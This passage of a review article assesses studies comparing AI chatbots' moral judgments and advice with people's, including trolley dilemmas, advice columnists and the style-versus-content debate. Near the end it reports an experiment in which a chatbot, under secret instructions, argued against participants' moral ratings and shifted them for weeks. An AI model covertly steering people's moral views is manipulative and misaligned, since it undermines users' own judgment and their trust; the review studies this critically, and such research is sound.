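| No | 30.7 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 19.4 |
| No clear answer | 26.1 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Refused to answer | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 33.1 |

Both models favored pulling the lever over pushing the person, as people do, so they would rate as equally human-like on a measure based only on the order of the two cases. But GPT-4o never said yes to pushing, while o1-mini said yes in about 60 percent of the cases in which it didn't refuse to answer.

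Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may make models' answers more utilitarian, perhaps because it is easier to calculate with numbers of deaths than with rights. They tested only two models on two dilemmas, which is weak evidence for that. The models differ in more than reasoning ability, and the researchers used only one wording of each question. The prompts also named the dilemmas ("You know the Trolley Problem"), so the models may have drawn on what philosophers have written about them. Because "yes" always meant acting, a general bias toward inaction would reduce the share of "yes" answers regardless of how the number of deaths affected a model's answers. The researchers describe any such test as a snapshot of one version of a model.

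### Results from newer models

The driverless-car and trolley results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the original 0.95 comes from one that was already out of date by then. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested the newer ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 500 items from ETHICS, the benchmark of clear-cut scenarios that also supplied a small part of Delphi's training data. Three people judged each item, and the majority verdict became the crowd label.

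All three models matched the majority on 88 to 89 percent of the items, but their results differed by subject. Claude, for example, matched it on 94 percent of questions about whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, but on only 82 percent of questions about fair treatment. Any two of the human judges agreed 88 percent of the time, which implies that the three people judging each item were unanimous on roughly 82 percent of the items. So most of the items were settled cases, at least among these five annotators.

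For some of the items, the judges and the models also marked which principles supported their verdict, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one judge marks harm and respect and another marks harm and honesty, the overlap is one-third.

For everyday moral questions, the overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three newest models. The figure for a person and a model also includes four smaller models. Machidon and colleagues rightly emphasize that models can reach the same verdicts as people on different grounds, but people did this with each other almost as often. The larger difference is that the newest models resembled one another much more than people did. Someone who gets matching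 answers to a dilemma from three chatbots learns less than they would from three people, because the chatbots are likely to overlook the same things.

The principles a model lists may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers on a rating scale predict the advice it would give. They gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard questionnaire on the five moral foundations, which include fairness and respect for authority. They then asked the same models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the advice supported.

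In Jung and colleagues' study, the models' questionnaire scores didn't match their advice. For example, a model that endorsed respect for authority on the questionnaire was not reliably more likely to recommend deferring to authority in a dilemma. Reversing the order of the answer options also made the models' answers much less consistent. Ratings of concrete actions might predict advice better, since the questionnaire consists largely of general statements. Still, these results are a reason to test the advice directly.

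## Studies in which people rated model moral advice against human advice

When people rated moral advice without knowing its source, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) did at least as well as the human writers in most comparisons. How impressive that is depends on the writers, who included undergraduates writing a few sentences and a philosopher who answers readers' letters in The New York Times.

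### Explanations by students and other non-experts

Aharoni and colleagues used ten short scenarios. Five described moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint to buy drugs, and five described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. They had 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explain why each act was or wasn't wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best student answer for each scenario, based partly on how much they agreed with it. The researchers kept GPT-4's first answer to each scenario instead of picking the best of several. They asked it to stay under 600 characters, and its answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers.

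The judges were 286 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They read all ten pairs before learning that a machine had written any of the passages. For each pair, they answered ten questions by choosing one passage or neither. GPT-4's lead is the number of times a judge chose GPT-4's passage minus the number of times the judge chose the student's, and it can range from -10 to 10.

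| Question | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| Which is more intelligent? | 3.0 |
| Which is more rational? | 2.4 |
| Which do you agree with more? | 2.1 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 1.5 |
| Which is more virtuous? | 1.2 |
| Which is fairer? | 1.1 |
| Which writer is the better person? | 1.1 |
| Which is more emotional, biased or compassionate? (three questions) | No significant difference |

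A judge who always stated a preference would give GPT-4 a lead of 2 by choosing it six times and the student four times. So GPT-4 won clearly on intelligence and more narrowly on virtue, but had no advantage in compassion.

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64). They calculate r by dividing a test statistic, 10.88, by the square root of the number of judges, so it reflects how consistently the judges preferred GPT-4 more than how strongly they preferred it. GPT-4's median lead, averaged over the ten questions, was only 1.4 out of 10.

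The lead was bigger for moral wrongs (a median of 0.9 out of 5) than for breaches of convention (0.4). Hardly anyone thinks armed robbery is acceptable, so on the moral scenarios the judges were probably comparing reasons and wording rather than verdicts. The student who wrote about the robbery stressed that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person. GPT-4's answer mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that the money would feed a cycle of addiction.

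GPT-4 passed the comparative Moral Turing Test, which requires only that the machine's answers be at least as good as people's. It failed the original version, in which judges try to pick out the machine. When the researchers first asked who had written the passages, only seven of the 286 judges guessed that a machine was involved. But once the judges knew that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, they identified it about 71 percent of the time, and four-fifths of them were right on more than half the pairs. Most said that word choice and length had helped them. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped the judges identify them, as Allen and colleagues had foreseen.

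In 2025, Danica Dillion, who led the 2023 study of GPT-3.5's moral ratings, and some of her colleagues from that study published a similar comparison in *Scientific Reports*. In its first part, 501 US adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by ordinary Americans. They rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

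Most people rarely have to explain in writing why something is wrong, and a language model can write tidy paragraphs on any subject. These results are therefore better evidence of how well models explain common moral judgments than of whether they could help with a hard decision. Comparing models with professional advice-givers is a harder test.

### Advice columnists

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took five questions from each of ten advice columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

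GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with another 400 people and had GPT-4 keep to the length of each published answer. GPT-4 still did better on every question. The reported test statistics imply that about 73 percent of people thought its answer was better overall and about 69 percent thought it was more empathetic.

That is a much bigger win than GPT-4 had in later studies that used only *The Ethicist*. The mix of columns may be one reason. A columnist like Miss Manners writes partly to entertain, and a witty reply may not seem very empathetic or complete.

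Unlike the judges in Aharoni and colleagues' study, these readers couldn't tell which answer came from GPT-4. They were right 54 percent of the time in the first survey and 49 percent in the second, no better than guessing. Even so, 77 percent in the first survey and 85 percent in the second said they would want a human to answer a question of their own. When they said this, many of them didn't know they had just preferred GPT-4's advice.

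In the second part of Dillion's 2025 study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*. Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, writes the column for The New York Times. People rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, but The Decoder reports no significant difference in how nuanced the two seemed.

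Maier, a researcher who has studied biases in AI's moral advice, said in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people rate models' advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than an expert ethicist's, but warned that this doesn't mean the advice is sounder. Dillion and colleagues claimed in their preprint's title that GPT-4o outperformed an expert ethicist. For the journal, they changed the claim to a model that "rivals" one, which fits a slight advantage better.

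### Whether the model had already read the column

*The Ethicist* is published online, so a model asked about an old dilemma from the column may have been trained on Appiah's answer and readers' replies to it. The model could then reuse his best points and avoid what readers had objected to, in which case raters would in effect be comparing his answer with a revised version of it.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the columns in Dillion's study. Howe and colleagues' questions had the same problem, since they went back to November 2019 and GPT-4's training data then ran to September 2021. Either model may have copied from its training data, though the overlap doesn't prove that it did.

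Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using 20 columns published between May and August 2023. They tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not changed since March of that year, so the model couldn't have seen the letters or Appiah's replies.

GPT-4 had probably been trained on a good deal of Appiah's earlier work, though. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) call this "highly likely" in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, the working paper that first reported these results. They also put one of his recent replies, about a family planning to disinherit children who marry outside the faith, into GPT-4's instructions as an example of his style. They adjusted the instructions until GPT-4's answers matched his in length and paragraphing, so that raters wouldn't simply be reacting to a different format. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's averaged 343.

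GPT-4 had to answer each dilemma afresh, but it did so by imitating Appiah, the columnist it was compared with. Terwiesch told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that it had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The tie shows that, in readers' judgment, GPT-4 could write a new *Ethicist* column about as well as Appiah, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 would have done as well if he and others like him had never published.

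### Ratings and choices by lay people, MBA students and experts

One of the letters came from a man who receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund and has let his spouse, a hard-working doctor, believe for 15 years that he is a consultant. He asked whether to confess. GPT-4's reply acknowledged that he may have wanted to be loved for himself, but pointed out that his spouse might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money, and encouraged him to tell the truth. Other letters were about infidelity, a friend who mistreats her nannies, and how four fans should share two Taylor Swift tickets.

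Meincke and colleagues recruited 100 people online and 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school. They also invited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 17 of whom took part. Some participants saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. None of the participants knew who had written the answers.

The ratings were almost identical. GPT-4's advice scored an estimated 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher, so the data rule out a big advantage for Appiah but are compatible with a small one for either. In the working paper, the experts' average scores were 4.94 for Appiah and 4.92 for GPT-4.

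When people had to choose, GPT-4 won 57 percent of the time. The last column below converts the researchers' statistical estimates into approximate percentages.

| Raters | Number of choices | Chose GPT-4 | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 517 | 59.6% | 54% to 68% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Ethics experts | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| Everyone | 890 | 57% | 50% to 64% |

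Only the results for lay people and for the whole sample are statistically significant. The experts' 55.5 percent comes from 11 people, because the other six were in the group that rated one answer at a time. That figure is compatible with experts preferring Appiah two times out of three, or GPT-4 three times out of four, so it doesn't establish whether ethics experts prefer one to the other.

A small difference in quality could produce both the tie in the ratings and the 57 percent win in direct choices. If readers' opinions of each answer follow a bell curve and each reader picks the answer they like more, a 57 percent preference corresponds to an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.4 points on this seven-point scale. That is within the margin of error of the ratings. Side-by-side choices also reveal small differences better, because each reader judges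 both answers to the same letter.

### How far "better than an ethicist" goes

Headlines about models surpassing human ethicists rest mainly on comparisons with the newspaper column of one distinguished philosopher, Appiah. The same readers might have rated another ethicist higher or lower. Appiah also wrote for a magazine audience, in about 340 words, and couldn't ask the letter writer questions first, as a counselor, a priest or a good friend usually would. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they evaluated his columns, not his ability to advise people in real life.

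Most of the raters were lay people who spent a few minutes on someone else's problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in Scientific American that a hurried reader might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length, and that there was no reason to trust the average crowd worker's judgment over Appiah's. This is a serious objection if the ratings are supposed to show whose advice is morally better. Readers' reactions are the right thing to measure if the aim is to learn whose advice people find useful, though the best judges would be the letter writers themselves. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask them, but the letters were anonymous.

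The expert panel partly answers Marcus's objection. Its members knew the subject, and those who compared the two answers spent a median of 39 minutes on the survey, compared with 29 for the online participants. But the researchers recruited the panel largely through their own contacts, and it was too small to support firm conclusions.

Terwiesch and Meincke also note that their measure penalizes controversial advice. On questions where informed people disagree, a high average rating may only mean that the advice offended nobody. For example, if everyone rates one answer 5 out of 7, while half of readers rate another 7 and the other half rate it 2, the first answer has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, even though half the readers would be better off with the second.

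The models in these studies are also out of date. OpenAI has replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o with more capable models. The newer models may give better advice, but the older models' ratings don't show how people would rate it.

### What happens when people know a machine wrote the advice

All the comparisons so far hid who wrote the advice, but people who consult a chatbot know it's a chatbot. In their second study, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 online participants to three groups. Each participant considered five of the same 20 dilemmas.

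| Group | What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Source shown | Both answers, labeled | 46.8% |
| Source hidden | Both answers, unlabeled | 53.7% |

The increase from 27 to 47 percent may partly reflect people becoming less averse to machine advice once they see how good it is, as the researchers suggest, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or "an AI such as ChatGPT", while the second said which of two pieces of advice was more useful. Someone could reasonably prefer to hear from a person and still find the AI's advice more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arose because they departed from the wording in their registered plan.

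The groups also consisted of different people, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. To find out whether good advice makes people more willing to ask a machine next time, researchers would have to ask people the first group's question after reading it.

The effect of the labels is much clearer, because the last two groups read the same texts and answered the same question. GPT-4 did about seven percentage points worse when the source was shown. With the labels, people rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale. Without them, they rated it 0.11 points less useful, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The labels could have made people think less of the machine's answer or more of the expert's.

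Meincke and colleagues describe the remaining 46.3 percent, who chose Appiah with the source hidden, as showing "algorithm aversion", meaning a reluctance to rely on a machine because it is a machine. This is an odd use of the term, since these people didn't know which answer came from a machine. Most of them presumably preferred Appiah's answer.

The 53.7 percent is also lower than the 59.6 percent that GPT-4 got from lay people on the same dilemmas in the earlier study. Both results favor GPT-4, but the larger and more recent study suggests that its advantage with these readers was very small. By the same conversion as before, 53.7 percent is about an eighth of a standard deviation.

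Four of the 20 dilemmas went against the trend: people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than others who had not yet read it. These dilemmas were about beachgoers who reserve a spot and leave, a department chair who wants to use ChatGPT for paperwork, an entrance fee at a Confederate site, and a reward for a stolen bicycle. Looking through the results afterwards, the researchers noticed that these were among the less emotional letters, and that Appiah told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4 was more abstract. Because they noticed this after the fact, it is only tentative evidence, but people with practical questions, such as whether to pay an entrance fee, may well want a direct answer.

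Google DeepMind published another comparison, *A moral Turing test*, in August 2026. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and rated how much they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75 percent of the time, much like the judges in Aharoni and colleagues' study. Unlike those judges, they showed no overall preference for either source in their agreement ratings. These participants were looking for machine-written text from the start, while Aharoni and colleagues' judges gave their ratings before they had any reason to look for it, which may explain some of the difference.

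### GPT-5 and other newer models

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people or models were better at finding a third option in dilemmas that offer two unsatisfactory ones. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

The writers had to propose a compromise and a reframing for each dilemma, in about 25 words each. A compromise keeps something important from both sides. A reframing changes the problem, for example by bringing in a person or principle missing from both options. In the trust-fund case, a compromise might be to tell the spouse about the fund but not yet the amount. A reframing might be to ask what kind of working life the spouse would choose if money were no concern, and to plan the disclosure around that.

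The human writers were graduate students or had graduate degrees. Sixty-one online raters, all with university degrees, then compared the proposals two at a time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each source won against the other three.

| Proposal and question | Human writers | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise: better overall | 29.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Compromise: more feasible | 33.3 | 49.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
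| Reframing: better overall | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Reframing: more morally acceptable | 27.5 | 65.5 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Reframing: more feasible | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |

Raters compared the human writers' compromises and reframings only with those written by models. They preferred the model's compromise about seven times out of ten and its reframing about three times out of four, a far wider gap than the one between GPT-4 and Appiah. The gap was narrower when raters judged whether a reframing would work in practice. On that measure, the human writers did about as well as GPT-5 and better than Qwen.

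Choi and colleagues also had three philosophy specialists design checklists based on three families of moral theory and use them to score 80 of the proposals. The results are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Checklist | Human writers | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and rights | 76.9 | 92.6 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Good consequences | 73.8 | 85.0 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| Good character | 72.7 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 83.2 |

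People trained in philosophy also favored the models, which were recent ones in this study. But they only judged the proposals. The people the models beat were asked to complete at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left around eight minutes for each dilemma and its two proposals, presumably less time than Appiah spends on a column. They also had to write in English, even if it wasn't their first language. More than half of the dilemmas were about what an AI system should do, and the rest were adapted from film plots, so few resembled a letter from a worried reader.

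In another part of the study, the researchers added a compromise and a reframing to each dilemma's two original options and had people choose what to do. People chose one of the added options 60.4 percent of the time when a human had written them and 62.2 percent when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, GPT-5's authorship made little visible difference to people's choices, although raters comparing proposals side by side had clearly preferred the models' writing.

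The 15 language models given the same choices picked the added options 41 percent of the time when humans had written them and 82 percent when GPT-5 had. The difference in dilemmas could explain some of this gap, but people faced the same dilemmas and showed almost no gap. Researchers who use a model instead of people to grade moral advice could therefore get results much more favorable to model-written advice.

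## Whether the ratings reflect style, source or moral quality

A model's advice usually makes different points from a person's, in different prose and often at greater length, and it sometimes reaches a different verdict. Readers rate all of this together, so there are at least four possible explanations for the high ratings that GPT-4 and similar models have received.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
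|---|---|
| The model makes better moral points | Its lead survives when both sets of points appear in the same prose |
| The model writes more fluent, formal prose | Its lead shrinks when it writes like the person, or when someone polishes the person's answer |
| The model writes more | Its lead disappears when the answers are the same length |
| The model says what the rater already thinks | Its lead comes mainly from raters who held its view beforehand |

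These explanations could all be partly true. Raters' beliefs about who wrote the advice can also affect their ratings, but they can't explain GPT-4's lead over the students, because almost none of the raters suspected a machine at the time.

### The argument over style

Aharoni and colleagues took some steps to limit the effect of style on their comparison of GPT-4 with undergraduates. They corrected grammatical slips in both sets of passages and deleted phrases like "in my opinion", because almost all of GPT-4's answers began that way. But they did not make GPT-4 write like a student, because they wanted to test the kind of answer people normally get from it.

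Warren, Nichols and colleagues responded in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) that such answers seem morally superior because of their wording. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), Liew, Tan and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that specialized vocabulary and sophisticated language can predispose people to see a machine as morally better. Aharoni and Nahmias, two of the original researchers, replied in the same journal. The two sides may not disagree much, because Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the original study for the idea that wording and structure may affect how intelligent a model seems.

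The original paper acknowledged that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. On the armed robbery, for example, the student wrote about harm to an innocent man and GPT-4 about the victim's rights. GPT-4's wording could be a grander way of making the student's point, or it could raise a separate consideration, since robbing someone violates their rights even if they come to no harm. Measuring the effect of style therefore requires deciding which differences count as style, which is partly a philosophical decision. Aharoni and colleagues suggested avoiding words altogether by having people and models express their moral responses as illustrations.

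The results fit the style explanation fairly well. GPT-4 led most on intelligence and rationality and did not lead on compassion. Formal prose would produce roughly this pattern, but careful reasoning could too. The results do count against the simpler idea that good writing raises every rating equally.

Liew and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a survey of 758 people, about 94 percent of them university students. The respondents read moral dilemmas and imagined asking a chatbot about them. Those who thought chatbots more intelligent or more likeable also credited them with more moral ability, although both relationships were small. Liew and colleagues suggest this may be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. But the survey asked about everything at once, so people could also be calling chatbots intelligent because they approve of their moral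 advice.

### Holding length and style constant

Length is the easiest explanation to test. GPT-4 still won easily when Howe and colleagues limited it to the length of the advice columnists' answers, so length can't be the main reason it beat them. Length may have helped GPT-4 more against the students, whose answers were somewhat shorter.

Meincke and colleagues also tried to hold style constant, by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah. Readers chose its advice 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent in Howe and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 wrote in its own style. GPT-4's usual prose may explain some of the difference, but the studies also used different columns, letters and questions. The comparison with the students is even less informative about style, because a distinguished philosopher is harder to beat than an undergraduate in an introductory course.

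Imitation doesn't isolate content either, because a model that copies a columnist's tone may also copy his habits of thought, such as looking at the problem from the spouse's side. One sample also doesn't remove every advantage in delivery. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their readers judged the advice and the writing together, and they call for research that separates the substance of a model's advice from its ability to phrase it smoothly.

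### What raters believe about the source

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri examined how people's guesses about an answer's source relate to whether they agree with it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003). Each answer had a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification. Another 153 people then judged about 45 answers each. They guessed the source of each answer, earning a small bonus when correct, and said separately whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

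The judges identified the source 64 percent of the time with davinci-002 and 71 percent with the more advanced davinci-003. Their agreement depended on the kind of scenario.

| Scenario | Whose answers judges agreed with more | Agreement with answers they thought a machine wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral, such as when to buy a computer | People's | Lower |
| Moral but impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar | No clear difference | Lower |
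| Moral and personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge | The models' | Lower |

In the personal dilemmas, people agreed more with the machines' answers, but they also agreed more with answers they thought were human. Garcia and colleagues describe this second effect as a bias against AI, possibly a preference for one's own group.

But the judges were only guessing who wrote each answer, so the study can't show that believing a machine wrote an answer made anyone disagree with it. Someone who found an answer cold might have guessed "machine" for that reason. The study has some evidence of this. Judges tended to disagree more with answers that used words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "lives", and in one set of answers they also took those words as a sign of a machine. But the models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several.

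Experiments that assign the label avoid this problem, and in two of them the labels worked against the model. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites Myers and Everett's (2025) finding that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice was identical. Meincke and colleagues' labels made readers less likely to choose GPT-4's advice.

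Describing an adviser as human may increase people's trust without increasing the advice's influence on them. In their first study, Landes and colleagues gave people model-written advice on everyday choices between their own interests and someone else's. They described the adviser either as a language model or as a human philosopher. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their answers by about the same amount either way.

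### Rewriting the machine's answers

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether making a machine's answers look more human would change how people responded to them. They had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications in one or two short sentences of under 120 characters, in simple language with occasional spelling mistakes. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in length and number of typos. A new group of 77 judges found them harder to identify as machine-written, and accuracy in the personal dilemmas fell below 60 percent. In those dilemmas, the judges also showed no significant preference for the machine's answers. The researchers infer that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

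This supports the style explanation less than it may appear to. Judges had shown no statistically significant preference for davinci-002's answers in the personal dilemmas even before those answers were rewritten. They clearly preferred davinci-003's answers, which were not rewritten. Shortening a justification to 120 characters can also remove reasons as well as polish. In the original answers, length, typos and the use of "I" helped predict whether judges guessed "human" but not whether they agreed with them.

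### Agreement with what the rater already thinks

People tend to approve of advice that supports their own view. In both Aharoni and colleagues' study and Dillion's 2025 study, raters agreed with the model more often than with the human writers. But a rater may agree with an answer because it matches what they already thought or because it convinced them. To tell which, researchers need to record each rater's view before showing them the advice.

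A model can also agree with judges more often than human writers do by giving the majority's verdict more consistently. Suppose 80 percent of people think it is wrong to push someone off the bridge. A randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen human writer will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If a model's verdict is always that pushing is wrong, the judge will agree with it 80 percent of the time, which gives the model a 12-point lead even if its reasons are no better than the writer's.

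Something like this may have happened in the personal dilemmas that Garcia and colleagues used. Their measure of agreement gave the verdict as much weight as the justification, and davinci-003 endorsed the sacrifice less often than people did. Davinci-002 endorsed it more often, and judges showed no clear preference for that model.

Prior beliefs also affect how people respond to a machine's verdict on a political subject. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) ran three preregistered studies with a total of 804 participants. Participants read stories about LGBTQ+ rights or environmental protection, with either a liberal or a conservative framing, in which an AI system had detected statistical anomalies suggesting prejudice. Their trust in the system, sense of its fairness and willingness to act on its verdict depended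 partly on whether the story fitted their moral and political beliefs, and partly on their general attitudes to AI. Because the system gave verdicts about suspected prejudice rather than written advice, the results support the agreement explanation only indirectly.

Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that GPT-4's good ratings could be a direct result of training that rewards agreeableness. They also see an opportunity in tailoring advice to a person's moral or religious preferences, for example by imitating Mother Teresa or the Dalai Lama. This could help someone who wants to live by a particular tradition, but it would probably also raise the ratings even if the advice got no better, because each reader would get an answer based on their own assumptions.

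### A chatbot that changed people's moral ratings

People can rate advice, but the advice can also change what they think about the case. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler.

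After rating each act, a participant spent five minutes talking to a chatbot based on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Four conversations were about the act, and four were about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. In the conversations about the act, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it brought up points such as irreversible harm and neglected duties. Participants rated the act again straight afterwards, and 47 rated it a third time 14 to 16 days later.

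| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate change was about half a point toward leniency and one and a quarter points toward strictness. Opinions about how much to punish the person changed less consistently.

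The two-week results are harder to interpret because of regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, so it tends to be lower the next time even if nobody has argued with the rater, and an unusually low one tends to be higher. Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, this effect would look like persuasion. The average for the neutral conversations can hide the effect, since the rises and falls partly cancel out.

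Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the high and low ratings in the neutral condition. Neither group changed significantly right after the conversation, so the immediate effect seems to be real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers see this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But since high ratings also fell when nobody had argued against them, the chatbot accounts for less of the two-week change than the table suggests. The researchers also describe the effect as growing over time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

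The neutral conversations about cats gave people no reason to reconsider a manager's nepotism, so some of the effect may come from spending five minutes thinking about the act. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the chatbot's intent, because the participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a participant could notice that a chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and still like it as much as one that chatted about pets. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a more direct test.

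### How advice can be persuasive, well rated and wrong

Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued that the teacher's act was worse or less bad than the participant thought, depending on their first rating and not on the facts of the case. Its success in changing a rating therefore doesn't show whether the new rating is better. If 8 is the right rating for hitting a pupil with a ruler, the chatbot would have improved the judgment of someone who started at 3 and worsened that of someone who started at 8.

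In Landes and colleagues' third study, a model recommended a course of action and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. In their second study, a model that had given inappropriate, off-topic advice earlier in the session was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. The researchers conclude that people defer to a model one response at a time, as long as the response seems good enough.

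On a more charitable reading of the third study, most people already know the reasons for picking up litter in a park, so a recommendation without reasons may be enough to remind them. Even then, the quality of the reasons given did not affect how much people were persuaded, except perhaps when the reasons were ridiculous. People who respond this way would have some protection against nonsense, but much less against advice that sounds sensible and overlooks something important.

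High ratings have a similar weakness. Suppose a man asks whether he may read his partner's messages because he suspects her of lying. One answer sympathizes with his anxiety and says trust has to be earned, so a quick look is understandable. Another says he should ask her and leave her phone alone. If most readers have been tempted to do the same, they may well find the first answer kinder and more balanced. Their ratings would accurately record how the advice struck them, but the advice could still be bad. Readers can mark an answer down for a missing consideration only if they think of it themselves.

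### How much each explanation accounts for

None of these studies measures how much each factor contributes to the models' advantage, but the evidence suggests that length explains little of GPT-4's success against columnists. Knowing the source cannot explain the advantage in blind ratings, and the advantage shrinks when raters are told the source. Style probably explains a good part of the lead over students and perhaps some of the lead over columnists. Raters' agreement with the verdicts probably contributes as well, particularly where a model consistently gives the majority's verdict.

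Better moral content may account for the rest. The most direct evidence is that the philosophy specialists in Choi and colleagues' study scored newer models' proposals above people's on checklists of moral considerations. The checklists directed attention to content, but polished wording may still have affected the scores. When GPT-4 imitated Appiah's style, any remaining advantage in content was too small to show in the usefulness ratings.

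An experiment could separate these explanations by recombining the content and style of each answer. Researchers would reduce a person's answer and a model's answer to plain lists of points, and have specialists confirm that nothing important was lost. They would then write up each list in both styles, at the same length. The results might look like this, using invented ratings on a seven-point scale.

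| | In the person's style | In the model's style |
|---|---|---|
| The person's points | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| The model's points | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Most studies compare only the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, which differ by 0.9. The other two cells show that style accounts for 0.6 of that difference and the points made for 0.3.

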